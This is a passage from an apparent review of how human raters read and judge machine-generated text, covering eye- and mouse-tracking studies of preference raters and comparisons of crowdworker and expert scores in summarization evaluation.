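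Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, tracked the eyes of 24 people with at least a master's degree as they compared pairs of responses from OpenAssistant, a collection of chatbot-style conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked. For each of 360 prompts, the team took the two responses that were furthest apart in the ranking and short enough to fit on the screen. The responses averaged 58 words. Participants read the prompt, read and rated each response in turn, and then picked the better one. They could skip up to 15 prompts that they felt unqualified to judge.

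He, Liu and colleagues (2026) present the GREAT dataset in *Eye Movement Features Can Predict Human Preferences on Machine-Generated Texts*. They tracked the eye movements of 38 non-native English speakers taking degrees taught in English. The students read pairs of model responses, averaging 65 words, from a set that already had human preference labels. They read the two responses one after the other, then saw both together and had 30 seconds to mark their preference on a five-point scale.

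In the fourth dataset, IFLLM, the raters asked the questions themselves. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, had Mechanical Turk workers choose a topic they wanted to know more about and ask one or two language models at least three questions. After each question, the workers scored the answer or compared the two models' answers. The data cover 1,336 such rounds and 59 workers. Software used webcam images to estimate where the worker was looking, and recorded the estimate and the mouse position about ten times a second. Workers had to scroll inside the answer box to read long answers.

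| Dataset | Raters | Average response | Display | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreferRead | 300 crowdworkers | 130–142 words | Side by side, blurred | Mouse |
| OASST-ETC | 24 graduates | 58 words | One at a time | Eyes |
| GREAT | 38 students | 65 words | One at a time, then together for the verdict | Eyes |
| IFLLM | 59 crowdworkers | Not given in words | One or two scrolling boxes | Eyes (webcam) and mouse |

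### Texts of about sixty words

Participants in OASST-ETC do not seem to have been skimming, although they did not fixate on 51 percent of the words in an average response, and careful readers skip only about one word in three. They made 0.78 fixations per word of text, and the first fixation on a word lasted 0.34 seconds on average. If later fixations were about as long, participants spent roughly 0.27 seconds per word of text, or about 226 words a minute. That is close to Brysbaert's average of 238 for ordinary reading. Strukelj and Niehorster found that skimmers save time by making fewer fixations, so skimmers should have finished sooner.

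The equipment may account for part of the 51 percent. A first fixation of 0.34 seconds is longer than the usual 0.2 to 0.25, which could mean that the software merged short fixations on neighbouring words. This would reduce the number of words with a recorded fixation without changing the total time. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues also had to assign each fixation to the nearest word and correct for the gradual vertical drift that affects eye trackers.

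The students in GREAT took 21.4 seconds for an average text, or about 182 words a minute. People reading in a second language are usually slower than native speakers, so this is a plausible speed for reading every line. The students made an average of 109 saccades per text, and 48 of them (44 percent) went backwards, three times the share among the Persian readers described earlier. Either the students re-read a great deal or the detection method also counted small movements that were not regressions, but in both cases they were clearly not rushing.

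Raters probably read texts of this length to the end, because the text fitted on one screen and stopping halfway would have saved only about ten seconds.

### Responses of 130 to 140 words

Coverage in PreferRead averaged 0.55 for responses and 0.59 for prompts. Raters may have read more than these figures suggest, because the 160-millisecond minimum excludes many short words, and de Langis and colleagues expect coverage well below 100 percent. PreferRead has no comparison group known to have read everything on the same blurred display, so the coverage that full reading would produce is unknown.

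The prompts are the closest thing to a baseline for the responses. If raters read the prompts in full, then full reading gives a coverage of about 0.59 with this method, and the responses come close at 0.55. But raters may have skimmed the prompts too, since some contain long replies from earlier in the conversation. In one example from de Langis and colleagues, the rater spent more time on the user's questions in the prompt than on the assistant's wordy answer.

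The position of the skipped words is better evidence. Raters rarely skipped words at the beginning of a response, apart from the label "Assistant:", and skipped more as it went on, especially in responses they rejected. The 160-millisecond minimum is the same throughout a response, so it could produce this pattern only if raters also moved the pointer faster towards the end. Whether they stopped or sped up, they paid less attention to the ends of the responses.

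De Langis and colleagues conclude that raters often decide before they have finished reading. The averages are consistent with that but do not show how many raters did so. If three raters in ten stopped halfway through a response and the other seven read all of it, average coverage would be 30 percent lower in the second half than in the first. It would be equally low if all ten reached the end but skipped 30 percent of the second half. Only in the first case would any raters know nothing about the ending.

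The paper also reports that raters skipped significantly more words in rejected responses (mean 21.71) than in chosen ones (mean 15.63). It is unclear how these means fit with a coverage of 0.55, which would leave about 64 words uncovered in a chosen response of 142 words and about 59 in a rejected response of 130. If the means are percentages, they imply coverage of about 0.84 for chosen responses and 0.78 for rejected ones, which is also far from 0.55.

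De Langis and colleagues do not define "skipped" clearly. It may mean words the pointer never touched, or words after the point where the rater stopped. If it means the latter, raters on average got about 89 percent of the way through the response they chose and 83 percent of the way through the one they rejected. The finding that raters skipped more in rejected responses is more reliable than the size of the difference. Response length cannot explain the difference, because the rejected responses were shorter and raters still skipped more words in them.

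The raters took about a minute and a half per pair of responses, roughly 20 seconds more than an ordinary reader needs to read both, but they probably spent much of that time moving the pointer. A time log alone would not have shown how much they read.

*Modeling Bottom-up Information Quality during Language Processing* (2025) notes that reading times from mouse tracking correlate strongly with those from eye trackers. This is weak evidence about the share of words that raters read, because two measures can correlate strongly even when one is consistently lower.

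### Longer responses in scrolling boxes

Chang and colleagues sorted the answers in IFLLM into short, medium and long, and traced how far into the text the workers were looking at each moment. They rescaled the time in each session to run from 0 to 1 so they could average sessions of different durations. With short answers, the workers reached the end quickly and went back over what they had read. With longer answers, they spent more of the session on the early part of the text.

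On a scale from 0 to 1, long and short answers would produce the same line if everyone read at a steady pace to the end. The line for long answers lagged behind, so the workers must have lingered on the early part, stopped before the end, or both. The average doesn't show which was more common. For medium and long answers, the mouse followed much the same path as the eyes, which is some evidence that the webcam did not create the pattern. For short answers, mouse and eye movements were only weakly related because workers did not need the mouse to scroll.

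Attention also peaked in different places in the two answers. It was highest on the opening words of the right-hand answer, and at the end of the first line and the beginning of the next few lines of the left-hand answer. Chang and colleagues take this as a sign that the layout changes where people direct their attention. But webcam estimates of gaze are imprecise, and an error of a few centimetres could move the peak from the opening words to the middle of the top lines.

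The workers also got through the left-hand answer faster than the right-hand one. This may be only because many of them started on the left and so were further behind in the right-hand answer for most of the session.

Averages like these describe few individual workers well. Chang and colleagues picked ten sessions at random and saw a lot of movement back and forth, and no two sessions looked much alike. When they grouped similar sessions, they found that some workers read through the answer quickly or slowly, then paused to give their verdict or type the next question. Others read to a certain point and then returned to earlier parts, kept a steady pace to the end, or barely read the answer.

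Raters who barely read are a different problem from raters who miss the last few lines. A group's average reading depth can be high even if a few raters saw almost nothing. If nine raters read a whole answer and one reads 5 percent of it, the average depth is about 90 percent, the same as if all ten had read about 90 percent.

### Going back over the text

De Langis and colleagues found that raters re-read at least one section in 54 percent of trials. The sections were the prompt and the two responses, and a section counted as re-read if the rater left it and later came back. The researchers ignored visits of less than a second because the pointer sometimes crosses a section by accident. Raters went back to the response they eventually chose in 38.4 percent of trials, to the prompt in 26.1 percent, and to the response they rejected in 25.4 percent.

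In 74 percent of cases where raters re-read anything, the last section they returned to was the response they chose. De Langis and colleagues suggest that the raters were checking their choice before submitting it. The order of events is also consistent with the second reading deciding their choice, or with some raters favouring the response freshest in their memory. Most raters re-read in some trials but not others, and the responses' similarity in meaning did not affect how often they did so.

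De Langis and colleagues also recorded each rater's *path*, the sequence of sections visited, and measured its length in moves between sections. Reading the prompt and then each response once takes two moves. The average was 2.47 moves, and 17.7 percent of raters made a *loop*, going back and forth between the two responses.

The average path is shorter than the re-reading rates imply. The three rates add up to 0.9 sections re-read per trial, and each return takes at least one extra move, so raters who visited all three sections should have averaged at least 2.9 moves. Either raters skipped a section in many trials, or the team used different rules to count paths and re-reading. The second seems more likely, because the first would mean that raters skipped the prompt or a response in about four out of ten trials.

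In PreferRead, re-reading was more common among raters who agreed with each other, and looping was more common among those who disagreed. Raters who disagreed also took slightly longer paths (2.56 moves against 2.42) and spent more time per word (338 milliseconds against 315). Agreement was low overall, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25, where 0 means raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 means they always agree. If raters picked the two options about equally often, two raters gave the same verdict on roughly 62 percent of items.

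One plausible explanation is that some pairs are hard to decide. A rater choosing between two almost equally good responses goes back and forth, takes longer, and may reach a different verdict from another rater. De Langis and colleagues suggest that going back once may be a sign of care. They give significance tests for re-reading and looping but not the rates, so the size of these differences is unknown. The tests may also overstate the certainty, because each rater's behaviour is counted in several comparisons.

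Coverage was almost the same for raters who agreed (0.58) and those who disagreed (0.57), so skimming was not associated with more disagreement in this sample. This does not show that the skimmers' verdicts were accurate. De Langis and colleagues also measured how much two raters focused on the same words, dividing the number of words both focused on by the number at least one focused on. The result was 0.16 for raters who agreed and 0.13 for those who disagreed, a difference that was not significant after correction for the number of tests. Two raters who each looked at a random 55 percent of the words would score 0.38, so the study must have counted far fewer words as "focused" than as covered.

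### Why rejected responses can get less reading or more time

PreferRead and OASST-ETC seem to contradict each other about how people read rejected responses. Raters in PreferRead skipped more of them, while participants in OASST-ETC spent more time on each word, with more fixations per word and longer first fixations. The differences in OASST-ETC were small, at 0.17 to 0.20 standard deviations overall and 0.20 to 0.26 in the 107 pairs that all three members of a group had judged.

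The two teams used different measures, and a rater can read less of a response while spending longer on the words they do read. Suppose that a rater compares two responses of 100 words:

| | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Words looked at | 60 | 45 |
| Time per word looked at | 250 ms | 300 ms |
| Total time | 15 s | 13.5 s |
| Coverage | 60% | 45% |
| Time per word of the whole response | 150 ms | 135 ms |

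Raters spend more time on each word they look at in the rejected response, but they spend less time on that response in total and cover less of it. The reading times in OASST-ETC appear to be averages over only the words that participants fixated, because 0.53 seconds per word is about what the paper's other figures imply for those words. Neither team reports the other's measure separately for chosen and rejected responses, so the two results do not conflict directly.

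This cannot be the whole explanation, because the fixation counts in OASST-ETC seem to include skipped words, and rejected responses still had more fixations per word. The way the teams displayed the responses probably matters more. Raters in PreferRead saw both responses at once and only had to say which was better, so they could leave the weaker one as soon as they had seen enough, much as a satisficing reader leaves a paragraph. Participants in OASST-ETC saw one response at a time and had to rate it before moving on. Each response was so short that they gained almost nothing by stopping early.

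A rater who has to finish a bad response may need longer for each word. *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (2025) explains that long reading times and little skipping are signs that readers find a text difficult. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues also ran a program that predicts eye movements from the text alone. It too predicted longer first fixations and reading times for rejected responses, although the difference in reading time was smaller than in the human data. So at least part of the extra time probably comes from the wording of the rejected responses rather than from judging them. Longer words cannot be the reason, since the chosen responses had longer words on average.

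In OASST-ETC, "chosen" and "rejected" refer to the ranking by the OpenAssistant volunteers. The study's 24 participants preferred the "rejected" response in 42 percent of trials, so the extra time they spent on rejected responses cannot simply reflect their dislike of them. A comparison based on the participants' own choices might give a different result.

IFLLM also showed workers pairs of responses side by side and found a similar pattern to PreferRead. The workers tended to spend more time on the response they preferred, and the further they got into the right-hand response, the more likely they were to prefer it. Chang and colleagues trained a model to predict each verdict from these traces. It was right 64 percent of the time, compared with about 55 percent for models given only the text. As with the relevance judges described earlier, reading more could be a cause or an effect of the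 preference.

GREAT is harder to place. He and colleagues tested whether three gaze measures could predict how good a text was, and predicted the direction of each effect in advance:

| Measure | Expected in better texts | Found in better texts |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent per pixel of text | Less | More |
| Number of backward saccades | More | More |
| Total fixation time | Less | Less |

As expected, the three measures together explained more of the variation in scores (9.9 percent) than the best single measure, time per pixel (6.4 percent). Adding a measure of how unpredictable the words were to a language model raised the combined figure to 11.9 percent.

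He and colleagues expected people to read good text faster, but found that they spent more time per pixel on it. They still describe their hypothesis as supported because they take longer viewing as a sign of engagement. That may be true, but it is a different hypothesis, and someone who accepts both explanations could count any result as support.

It is also odd that better texts had more time per pixel but less total fixation time. This could happen if the better texts were generally shorter, but then readers should have made fewer backward saccades on them, and they made more. None of the regressions includes text length, which directly affects both total time and the number of saccades. With only 39 texts, a few unusual ones could also have a large influence.

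The scores in these regressions came from the original preference labels, not from the students who read the texts. The students agreed with the labels in 80 percent of cases, so the difference may not be large. In a separate test, He and colleagues predicted the students' own preferences. For pairs in which a student had a strong preference, a model that used only the text was right 60.1 percent of the time, and adding two of the gaze measures raised this to 63.9 percent. When they included weak preferences and ties, the best combination of measures raised accuracy only from 50.5 to 51.7 percent.

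Long looking is therefore hard to interpret in any of these datasets. De Langis and colleagues show an item in which a user asks for interesting flavourings for beef patties, and one response includes an off-topic claim that mayonnaise is used as a weapon. The rater's pointer stayed longest around that claim. The rater may have been amused, puzzled or annoyed by it, but still chose that response.

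### Who and what the recordings leave out

None of the four datasets shows which words raters read in a really long response. De Langis and colleagues left out the longest tenth of the items in their source to avoid burdening raters. The longest remaining response had 338 words, which takes less than a minute and a half to read. IFLLM includes responses long enough to scroll, but a webcam cannot show which words a worker saw. Raters skip more towards the end of a 140-word response, so they probably skip a larger share of a 900-word one, but these recordings do not show how much larger.

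Recording also changes how people read. The blurred display in PreferRead slowed raters down, but eight of the 68 people in the pilot survey were positive about the mouse tracking, and some felt the small window helped them concentrate. In IFLLM, Chang and colleagues encouraged workers to move the mouse to wherever they were looking, kept them on each topic for at least 90 seconds, and had them summarise the conversation afterwards. Participants in OASST-ETC and GREAT sat in front of an eye tracker.

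The raters in all four studies knew their reading was being recorded. Crowdworkers on an ordinary annotation job usually know only that someone will see their verdict, and they may read less. None of the studies compared recorded raters with unrecorded ones, so the size of this effect is unknown.

The teams' rules for cleaning their data affect the results to different degrees. De Langis and colleagues removed only trials in which the rater had looked at less than 10 percent of the words, which made up 1.9 percent of trials. They suggest that some of these raters had clicked ahead by accident, since the software did not let them go back. If raters had looked at 5 percent of the words in each of these trials, including them would lower the average share of words looked at from 55 to 54 percent.

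He and colleagues removed 83 of their 570 pairs, partly because some reading times were more than two standard deviations from the mean. In the remaining data, the mean was 21.4 seconds and the standard deviation 9.4, so a student would have had to finish a 65-word text in under three seconds to be removed for reading too fast. The rule mainly removes slow readers. They also removed recordings with too few valid gaze points. This rule was meant for technical failures, but it could have caught some students who barely looked at the text.

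Chang and colleagues did the most to exclude people who read little. At first they admitted only workers with Mechanical Turk's "master" status, and later accepted anyone with at least 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of 97 percent. They then calculated two averages for each of the 83 workers who took part. The share of recorded gaze that fell inside the response boxes had to be at least 0.75. Reading depth, the position of the furthest character the worker looked at divided by the length of the response, had to be at least 0.3, so a worker who usually stopped a third of the way through would have passed.

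Thirty-nine of the 83 workers, or 47 percent, fell below at least one of the two minimums. A worker who did read could still miss the first minimum by looking at the keyboard or having a poor webcam, so Chang and colleagues also checked the summaries these workers had written. They removed 24 of the 39 workers from the dataset and kept the other 15.

The 24 workers made up 29 percent of the participants but had done only 9.4 percent of the tasks, about a quarter as many each as the workers who stayed. Without this check, their verdicts would have remained in the data, and their share of the data would have been larger if they had been the busiest workers.

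## Crowdworkers and experts judging summaries

The eye- and mouse-tracking studies recorded crowdworkers or people at universities, but none of them had both groups read the same texts. Researchers in automatic summarization have several times given the same summaries to crowdworkers and experts and compared their scores, but they rarely record how much either group read.

The two groups can differ in three ways. Crowdworkers may be more generous or stricter than experts, put the summaries in a different order, or simply give more erratic scores. A simple formula keeps these apart:

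*crowdworker's score = expert's score + shift + preference + noise*

The shift is the same for every summary. The preference depends on the summary, and most crowdworkers share it. The noise varies from one crowdworker to the next. In the example below, experts give three summaries scores of 4, 3 and 2.

| | Summary X | Summary Y | Summary Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Crowdworkers with a shift | 5 | 4 | 3 |
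| Crowdworkers with a different preference | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Three crowdworkers with noise | 5, 2, 5 | 1, 3, 5 | 4, 1, 1 |

A constant shift in scores doesn't matter if the researcher only wants to know which summary is best. Reducing noise costs money, because averaging over *n* raters divides its standard deviation by √*n*, so halving it takes four times as many raters. In the last row, the three scores for each summary average to the expert's score. Averaging doesn't remove a preference that crowdworkers share, however many the researcher hires.

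### Eight systems at the 2009 Text Analysis Conference

In *Non-Expert Evaluation of Summarization Systems is Risky*, Gillick and Liu (2010) tested whether Mechanical Turk workers could reproduce an expert ranking of summarization systems. The expert scores came from a common test at the 2009 Text Analysis Conference, which research groups entered with their own systems. For each of 44 topics, a system had to summarize ten related news articles in 100 words. One of eight experts scored each summary from 1 to 10 for overall quality and for linguistic quality.

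Gillick and Liu estimate 25 minutes to read or skim a topic's ten articles and 5 minutes to assess each summary, so comparing two systems on 30 topics would take 17.5 hours. They therefore did not show workers the articles. Each worker read the topic, two reference summaries by experts, and then the system's summary, which they scored for overall quality, linguistic quality and information content. Two workers scored each summary at 7 cents apiece, and the evaluation cost $55.

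Gillick and Liu chose eight systems from across the range of expert scores. System F was a baseline that copied the opening sentences of the most recent article, up to 100 words.

| System | Overall: experts | Overall: crowdworkers | Linguistic: experts | Linguistic: crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.16 | 7.03 | 5.64 | 7.27 |
| B | 4.84 | 6.78 | 5.27 | 6.97 |
| C | 4.50 | 6.51 | 4.93 | 6.85 |
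| D | 4.20 | 6.15 | 4.09 | 6.59 |
| E | 3.91 | 6.19 | 4.70 | 6.54 |
| F (baseline) | 3.64 | 7.06 | 6.70 | 7.78 |
| G | 3.57 | 5.82 | 3.43 | 6.33 |
| H | 3.20 | 5.75 | 5.23 | 6.06 |

Crowdworkers rated overall quality higher than experts did, by a similar amount for most systems. They scored seven of the systems between 1.9 and 2.6 points higher and ranked those seven in the same order as the experts, except that they swapped D and E, which they scored only 0.04 points apart. They scored the baseline 3.4 points higher, which moved it from sixth place in the experts' ranking to first in theirs.

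The crowdworkers scored F 0.03 points above A, but the differences between their scores for F and for A, B and C were not significant. The experts scored A, B and C significantly higher than F. Both groups gave F the highest score for linguistic quality, as might be expected of consecutive sentences written by a journalist. Gillick and Liu conclude that amateurs either care more about readability than experts do or find it easier to recognise.

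The crowdworkers' scores were also noisy. Two workers scoring the same summary differed by 2.4 points on average for overall quality, while the crowd's average scores for the best and worst systems were only 1.3 points apart. If the noise is roughly normal, a 2.4-point average difference implies a standard deviation of about 2.1 points per score. Each system had 88 scores, so the noise in its average should be only about 0.2 points. That is too little to explain the baseline's rise, so at least this error comes from a preference the workers shared.

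Gillick and Liu also calculated how much of the variation in overall scores they could predict from the judge, the topic or the system alone.

| Scores from | Judge | Topic | System |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 28% | 40% | 13% |
| Crowdworkers | 44% | 13% | 5% |

Gillick and Liu stress that who judged a summary mattered most for crowdworkers' scores and that the system mattered very little. The 44 percent explained by the judge is probably inflated. Workers averaged just over five summaries each, so there must have been well over a hundred workers, and this analysis used only one score for each of the 352 summaries. With that many judges and so few scores, the judge would explain roughly 30 percent by chance alone. The figures for systems don't have this problem, because both groups scored the same eight systems. The system explained less than half as much of the crowdworkers' scores as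 of the experts', which makes it harder to rank systems from crowd scores.

The experts were not perfectly consistent either. The 4,576 summaries submitted to the conference included 226 identical pairs. The expert gave both copies the same overall score in 53 percent of these pairs, and scores within a point of each other in 93 percent.

Gillick and Liu got these results after admitting only workers with an approval rate of at least 96 percent on past work and rejecting nearly 30 percent of submissions because the worker had finished in under 25 seconds. Many of the rejected workers had given 10s for everything. At Brysbaert's average reading speed, 25 seconds is enough for about 100 words, and the two references and the summary totaled about 300. A worker who took 30 seconds would have passed the 25-second check without time to read more than one of the three. Raising the pay from 7 to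 10 cents led to more rejections, perhaps because it attracted workers mainly interested in the money.

Gillick and Liu first asked workers to compare two summaries directly, and gave this up partly because the answers were inconsistent. The same worker could prefer *y* to *x* and *z* to *y*, but prefer *x* to *z*.

### SummEval

Ten years later, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, repeated the comparison with neural summarization systems and let everyone see the source. They took 100 news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail and a summary of each by 16 systems. Five crowdworkers and three experts scored each summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities:

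- *coherence*, whether the sentences build on each other
- *consistency*, whether the article supports every statement
- *fluency*, the quality of the individual sentences
- *relevance*, whether the summary picks out the important content

Raters saw each article with its summaries in groups of five. The crowdworkers had at least 10,000 approved tasks and a 97 percent approval rate, came from English-speaking countries, and earned about $12 an hour. The experts had written conference papers or a thesis on summarization.

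After a first round of scoring, the experts reviewed the scores on which any two of them differed by more than two points. They could see each other's scores and discussed contested cases. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.41 in the first round to 0.71 in the second. The crowdworkers, who had only one round, had an alpha of 0.49, slightly higher than the experts' before discussion.

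Fabbri and colleagues then averaged each group's scores for every summary and found a correlation close to 0 between the groups. Noise cannot explain a result that low. Single crowdworkers had an agreement of 0.49, so the average of five should have a reliability of about 0.83, by the standard formula for averaging raters. The same formula gives about 0.88 for three experts with an agreement of 0.71. If both groups had been judging the same thing, their averages should have correlated at roughly 0.85. The crowdworkers were therefore agreeing on something other than what the experts were scoring.

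One example in SummEval is an article about a Queen's Guard soldier who slipped on a manhole cover. The table shows the average scores for three of its summaries, with experts first and crowdworkers second.

| Summary | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and well written | 5.0 / 3.4 | 5.0 / 3.8 | 5.0 / 3.4 | 5.0 / 3.8 |
| Has the incident "caught on a manhole cover" | 2.7 / 3.2 | 2.0 / 3.4 | 4.7 / 3.4 | 3.7 / 4.0 |
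| Accurate, but repeats "camera" three times | 3.3 / 3.0 | 5.0 / 3.2 | 1.7 / 2.8 | 4.3 / 3.2 |

The experts' scores range from 1.7 to 5.0, and the crowdworkers' only from 2.8 to 4.0. Fabbri and colleagues suggest that crowdworkers formed one overall impression and let it influence all four scores. They also write that crowdworkers mistook the repetition in the last summary for a factual problem. That is only partly right, because fluency was that summary's lowest score from both groups.

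Two later papers analyze the same data. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports that agreement among experts was 0.80 for consistency, 0.59 for fluency and 0.40 for relevance, while agreement among crowdworkers was between 0.48 and 0.51 for every quality, so crowdworkers agreed with each other about relevance more than experts did. Agreement between the two groups was highest for relevance, at only 0.25. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) compares how individual raters ranked the systems for relevance, and finds that experts agreed with each other far more than crowdworkers did.

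SummEval also qualifies the 2010 finding about copying opening sentences. Its experts rated a baseline that copies an article's first three sentences 4.16 for coherence and 4.14 for relevance. These scores were close to those of the best neural systems and well above those of the human reference summaries, at 3.26 and 3.77. The baseline does well on a single article because news articles usually begin with the main points. The 2009 task required answering a specific request using ten articles, and the opening of one article seldom provides that answer.

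### Where crowd and expert scores came closer

Iskender, Polzehl and Möller (2020), in *Best Practices for Crowd-based Evaluation of German Summarization*, objected that the earlier studies had not tested workers on the task beforehand. Their own study used 50 summaries, averaging 63 words, of threads from a Deutsche Telekom customer forum. They required workers to pass a German test and a trial in which they scored deliberately good and bad summaries, discarded any answer that took less than 90 seconds, and collected scores from 24 workers for each summary on nine qualities. Their experts were two master's students in linguistics.

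Average crowd scores had a rank correlation with expert scores of 0.83 for structure and coherence, 0.73 for overall quality and 0.62 for informativeness. (A rank correlation is 1 when two sets of scores put the items in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated.) The lowest correlation, 0.46, was for the usefulness of the forum posts themselves. A plain average of the crowd scores worked at least as well as three more elaborate ways of combining them.

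The difference from SummEval may not be due to the screening alone. Iskender and colleagues had almost five times as many workers per summary, and they chose their 50 summaries from across the whole range of quality, five from each of ten bands. Correlations are higher when items differ a lot, because even an inattentive rater can tell a very bad summary from a very good one. They sorted the summaries into bands using scores from an earlier group of crowdworkers, and this may also have favoured summaries that crowdworkers find easy to rate.

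The same study is one of the few to look at reading effort. Iskender and colleagues split the summaries at the median by summary length, by the length of the forum posts and by how hard the posts were to read. Crowd scores were closer to expert scores for short summaries, short threads and easy posts, except on informativeness, where agreement was better for long summaries. The researchers conclude that crowdworkers can replace experts for rather short summaries of easy texts.

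The evidence that reading effort affected agreement with the experts is weaker than it looks. Workers answered the questions on overall quality, grammar, clarity of reference, focus and coherence before they saw the forum posts, so long or difficult posts cannot have tired them yet. But agreement on these qualities was also lower when the posts were long or difficult. Summaries of long threads may be harder to judge for other reasons, or the difference may be due to chance, since each half had only 25 summaries. The split by summary length doesn't have the timing problem, because workers always saw the summary.

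Iskender and colleagues also found that correlations with the experts stopped improving much after five to eight workers per summary. In a second paper, *Reliability of human evaluation for text summarization* (Iskender, Polzehl and Möller, 2021), they repeatedly drew three of the 24 workers at random and correlated their average ratings with those of three other workers from an earlier experiment. The correlations ranged from 0.2 to 0.75. The correlation between two random groups of 12 averaged 0.87 for overall quality. Iskender and colleagues therefore recommend about ten workers per summary, whereas Gillick and Liu had used two and SummEval had used five.

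In the 2021 study, 71 people also scored the same summaries in a laboratory. Their scores matched the crowdworkers' more closely than either group's matched the experts', so the online setting does not seem to explain the crowdworkers' disagreement with the experts. On machine-written summaries, crowdworkers gave lower scores than experts for five of the nine qualities, and some complained that the texts were "robotic". Gillick and Liu's workers had given higher scores than the experts, so researchers cannot correct crowdworkers' scores by always subtracting a fixed amount.

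### Experts who have talked to each other

The two linguistics students disagreed about as much as strangers would until Iskender and colleagues had them meet to discuss their differences. This table shows agreement between experts before and after they discussed their scores. Cohen's kappa, like alpha, corrects for chance agreement. The last row comes from *LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization* (2025), in which three experienced raters scored 700 model summaries of product reviews on seven qualities.

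| Summaries | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval, news | Alpha | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Forum threads, human summaries (overall quality) | Kappa | 0.23 | 0.64 |
| Forum threads, machine summaries (overall quality) | Kappa | −0.04 | 0.72 |
| Product reviews (average of seven qualities) | Not named | 0.70 | 0.86 |

Some of the increase in agreement is genuine, since an expert who missed an error will probably change the score when a colleague points it out. But people who meet in order to agree tend to do so, and Iskender and colleagues acknowledge that the effort they put into the meetings influenced the scores. In both SummEval and the German studies, the experts had discussed their scores and the crowdworkers had not, so the gap between the groups includes the effect of discussion as well as expertise. Iskender and colleagues planned to hold similar sessions for crowdworkers,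 which would help separate the two effects.

They also question whether expert scores are always the right target, and suggest that ordinary users should evaluate summarizers made for them. On that view, the German crowdworkers' lower scores for machine summaries would reflect readers' judgments rather than a mistake. The crowdworkers' scores in the manhole example are harder to defend, because ordinary readers also need a summary to be true.

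### Spending a fixed budget

In *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, Steen and Markert (2021) asked how researchers should spread a fixed number of judgements. They recruited 60 crowdworkers on Prolific for each of two qualities, coherence and repetition. The workers judged four systems' summaries of 100 news articles, along with the human reference summaries. Three workers judged each summary, and no worker saw more than five articles.

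In Steen and Markert's study, workers who scored coherence from 1 to 7 agreed little on individual summaries, with an alpha of 0.22. But when Steen and Markert split the judgements at random into two halves that shared neither workers nor articles, the systems' average scores in the two halves had a correlation of 0.96. When workers ranked the summaries instead, alpha rose to 0.43 and the correlation to 0.98. For repetition, scoring was more reliable than ranking, probably because most summaries had no repetition and workers who ranked them had to put equally good ones in an arbitrary order.

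They also found that, for comparing systems, one judgement each on many summaries is better than several judgements on fewer. The reason is that a system's average score is uncertain both because some articles suit it better than others and because raters are noisy. With *D* articles and *k* judgements per summary, the uncertainty is roughly:

*variance of the average = V/D + E/(D × k)*

*V* is the variance in the system's quality from article to article, and *E* is the variance of the noise in one judgement. Suppose *V* is 1, *E* is 2 and the budget is 300 judgements per system. Three judgements on each of 100 summaries give a variance of 0.010 + 0.007 = 0.017. One judgement on each of 300 summaries gives 0.003 + 0.007 = 0.010. The second term depends only on the total number of judgements, so with a fixed budget, repeating judgements on the same summary only increases the first term.

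This advice differs from Iskender and colleagues' recommendation of ten workers per summary because the two have different aims. Ten workers are needed to measure the quality of a particular summary, while a researcher ranking two systems only needs accurate averages. Preference comparisons for training a reward model are closer to the first case, because the model learns from each individual judgment.

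Using too few judges can also make equally good systems appear to differ. Steen and Markert simulated studies in which all systems were equally good but raters differed in which systems they liked. When only three raters judged all 100 articles, standard significance tests found a difference in about 40 percent of the simulations, compared with the 5 percent the tests are meant to allow. They also surveyed 95 human evaluations in summarization papers, 58 of which did not report the total number of raters.

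Steen and Markert used no expert judges. Their correlation of 0.96 shows that a second group of crowdworkers would rank the systems almost the same way, but not whether experts would. A large enough crowd in 2010, for example, might have consistently rated the copying baseline level with the best systems.

### Screening workers

Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022), in *A Needle in a Haystack*, tried to find good crowdworkers before the main task. They started with 200 Mechanical Turk workers who had more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99 percent. After training, the workers answered six yes-or-no questions about each of three summaries. One of the documents contained a highlighted instruction to ignore the task and pick certain answers.

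Sixty-two workers missed that instruction. Only 26 followed it and made at most one mistake on the summaries. They went on to an hour-long test in which they scored 40 summaries for how well each captured the important information. Twelve finished it, or 6 percent of the workers who had originally started. Finding each of the 12 cost about $43.

Eight of the 12 then scored how much information candidate summaries shared with a reference summary. Their alpha was 0.53, compared with 0.08 for 276 unscreened workers. Zhang and colleagues tried to improve the unscreened scores by keeping only workers who had spent at least a suggested reading time and had done three or more tasks. That left 25 workers, and the alpha hardly changed.

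On a random sample of 50 questions, however, the screened workers' scores had a correlation of 0.03 with the experts'. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from −0.61 to 0.65, so the result is compatible with both strong agreement and strong disagreement. The interval is about as wide as a sample of ten would give, and it is not clear why a sample of 50 produced it. GPT-4's scores had a correlation of 0.83 with the experts' on the same sample.

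During the hour-long test, one worker agreed with the others much less than the rest did, and removing that worker raised alpha from 0.40 to 0.45. According to the log, the worker usually submitted scores before the suggested time for reading the article had passed, and Zhang and colleagues suspect a lack of good faith. But they based the suggested time on a reading speed of 130 words a minute. Someone reading at Brysbaert's average of 238 would finish in little more than half that time, so the early submissions are weaker evidence against this worker than the low agreement.

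### Freelance writers as judges

The reference summaries in SummEval and many other studies come from the bullet points that newspapers print next to articles, and they are often poor. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) had Mechanical Turk workers score summaries by ten language models, and the reference summaries scored below those of most models. The researchers then paid six experienced freelance writers $4 an article to write new reference summaries of about 50 words.

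Mechanical Turk workers scored a sample of the new summaries. They rated the writers' summaries slightly more coherent than those of the best model, a version of GPT-3 called Instruct Davinci (4.39 against 4.26), but slightly less relevant (4.26 against 4.40) and slightly less faithful to the article (93 against 98 percent).

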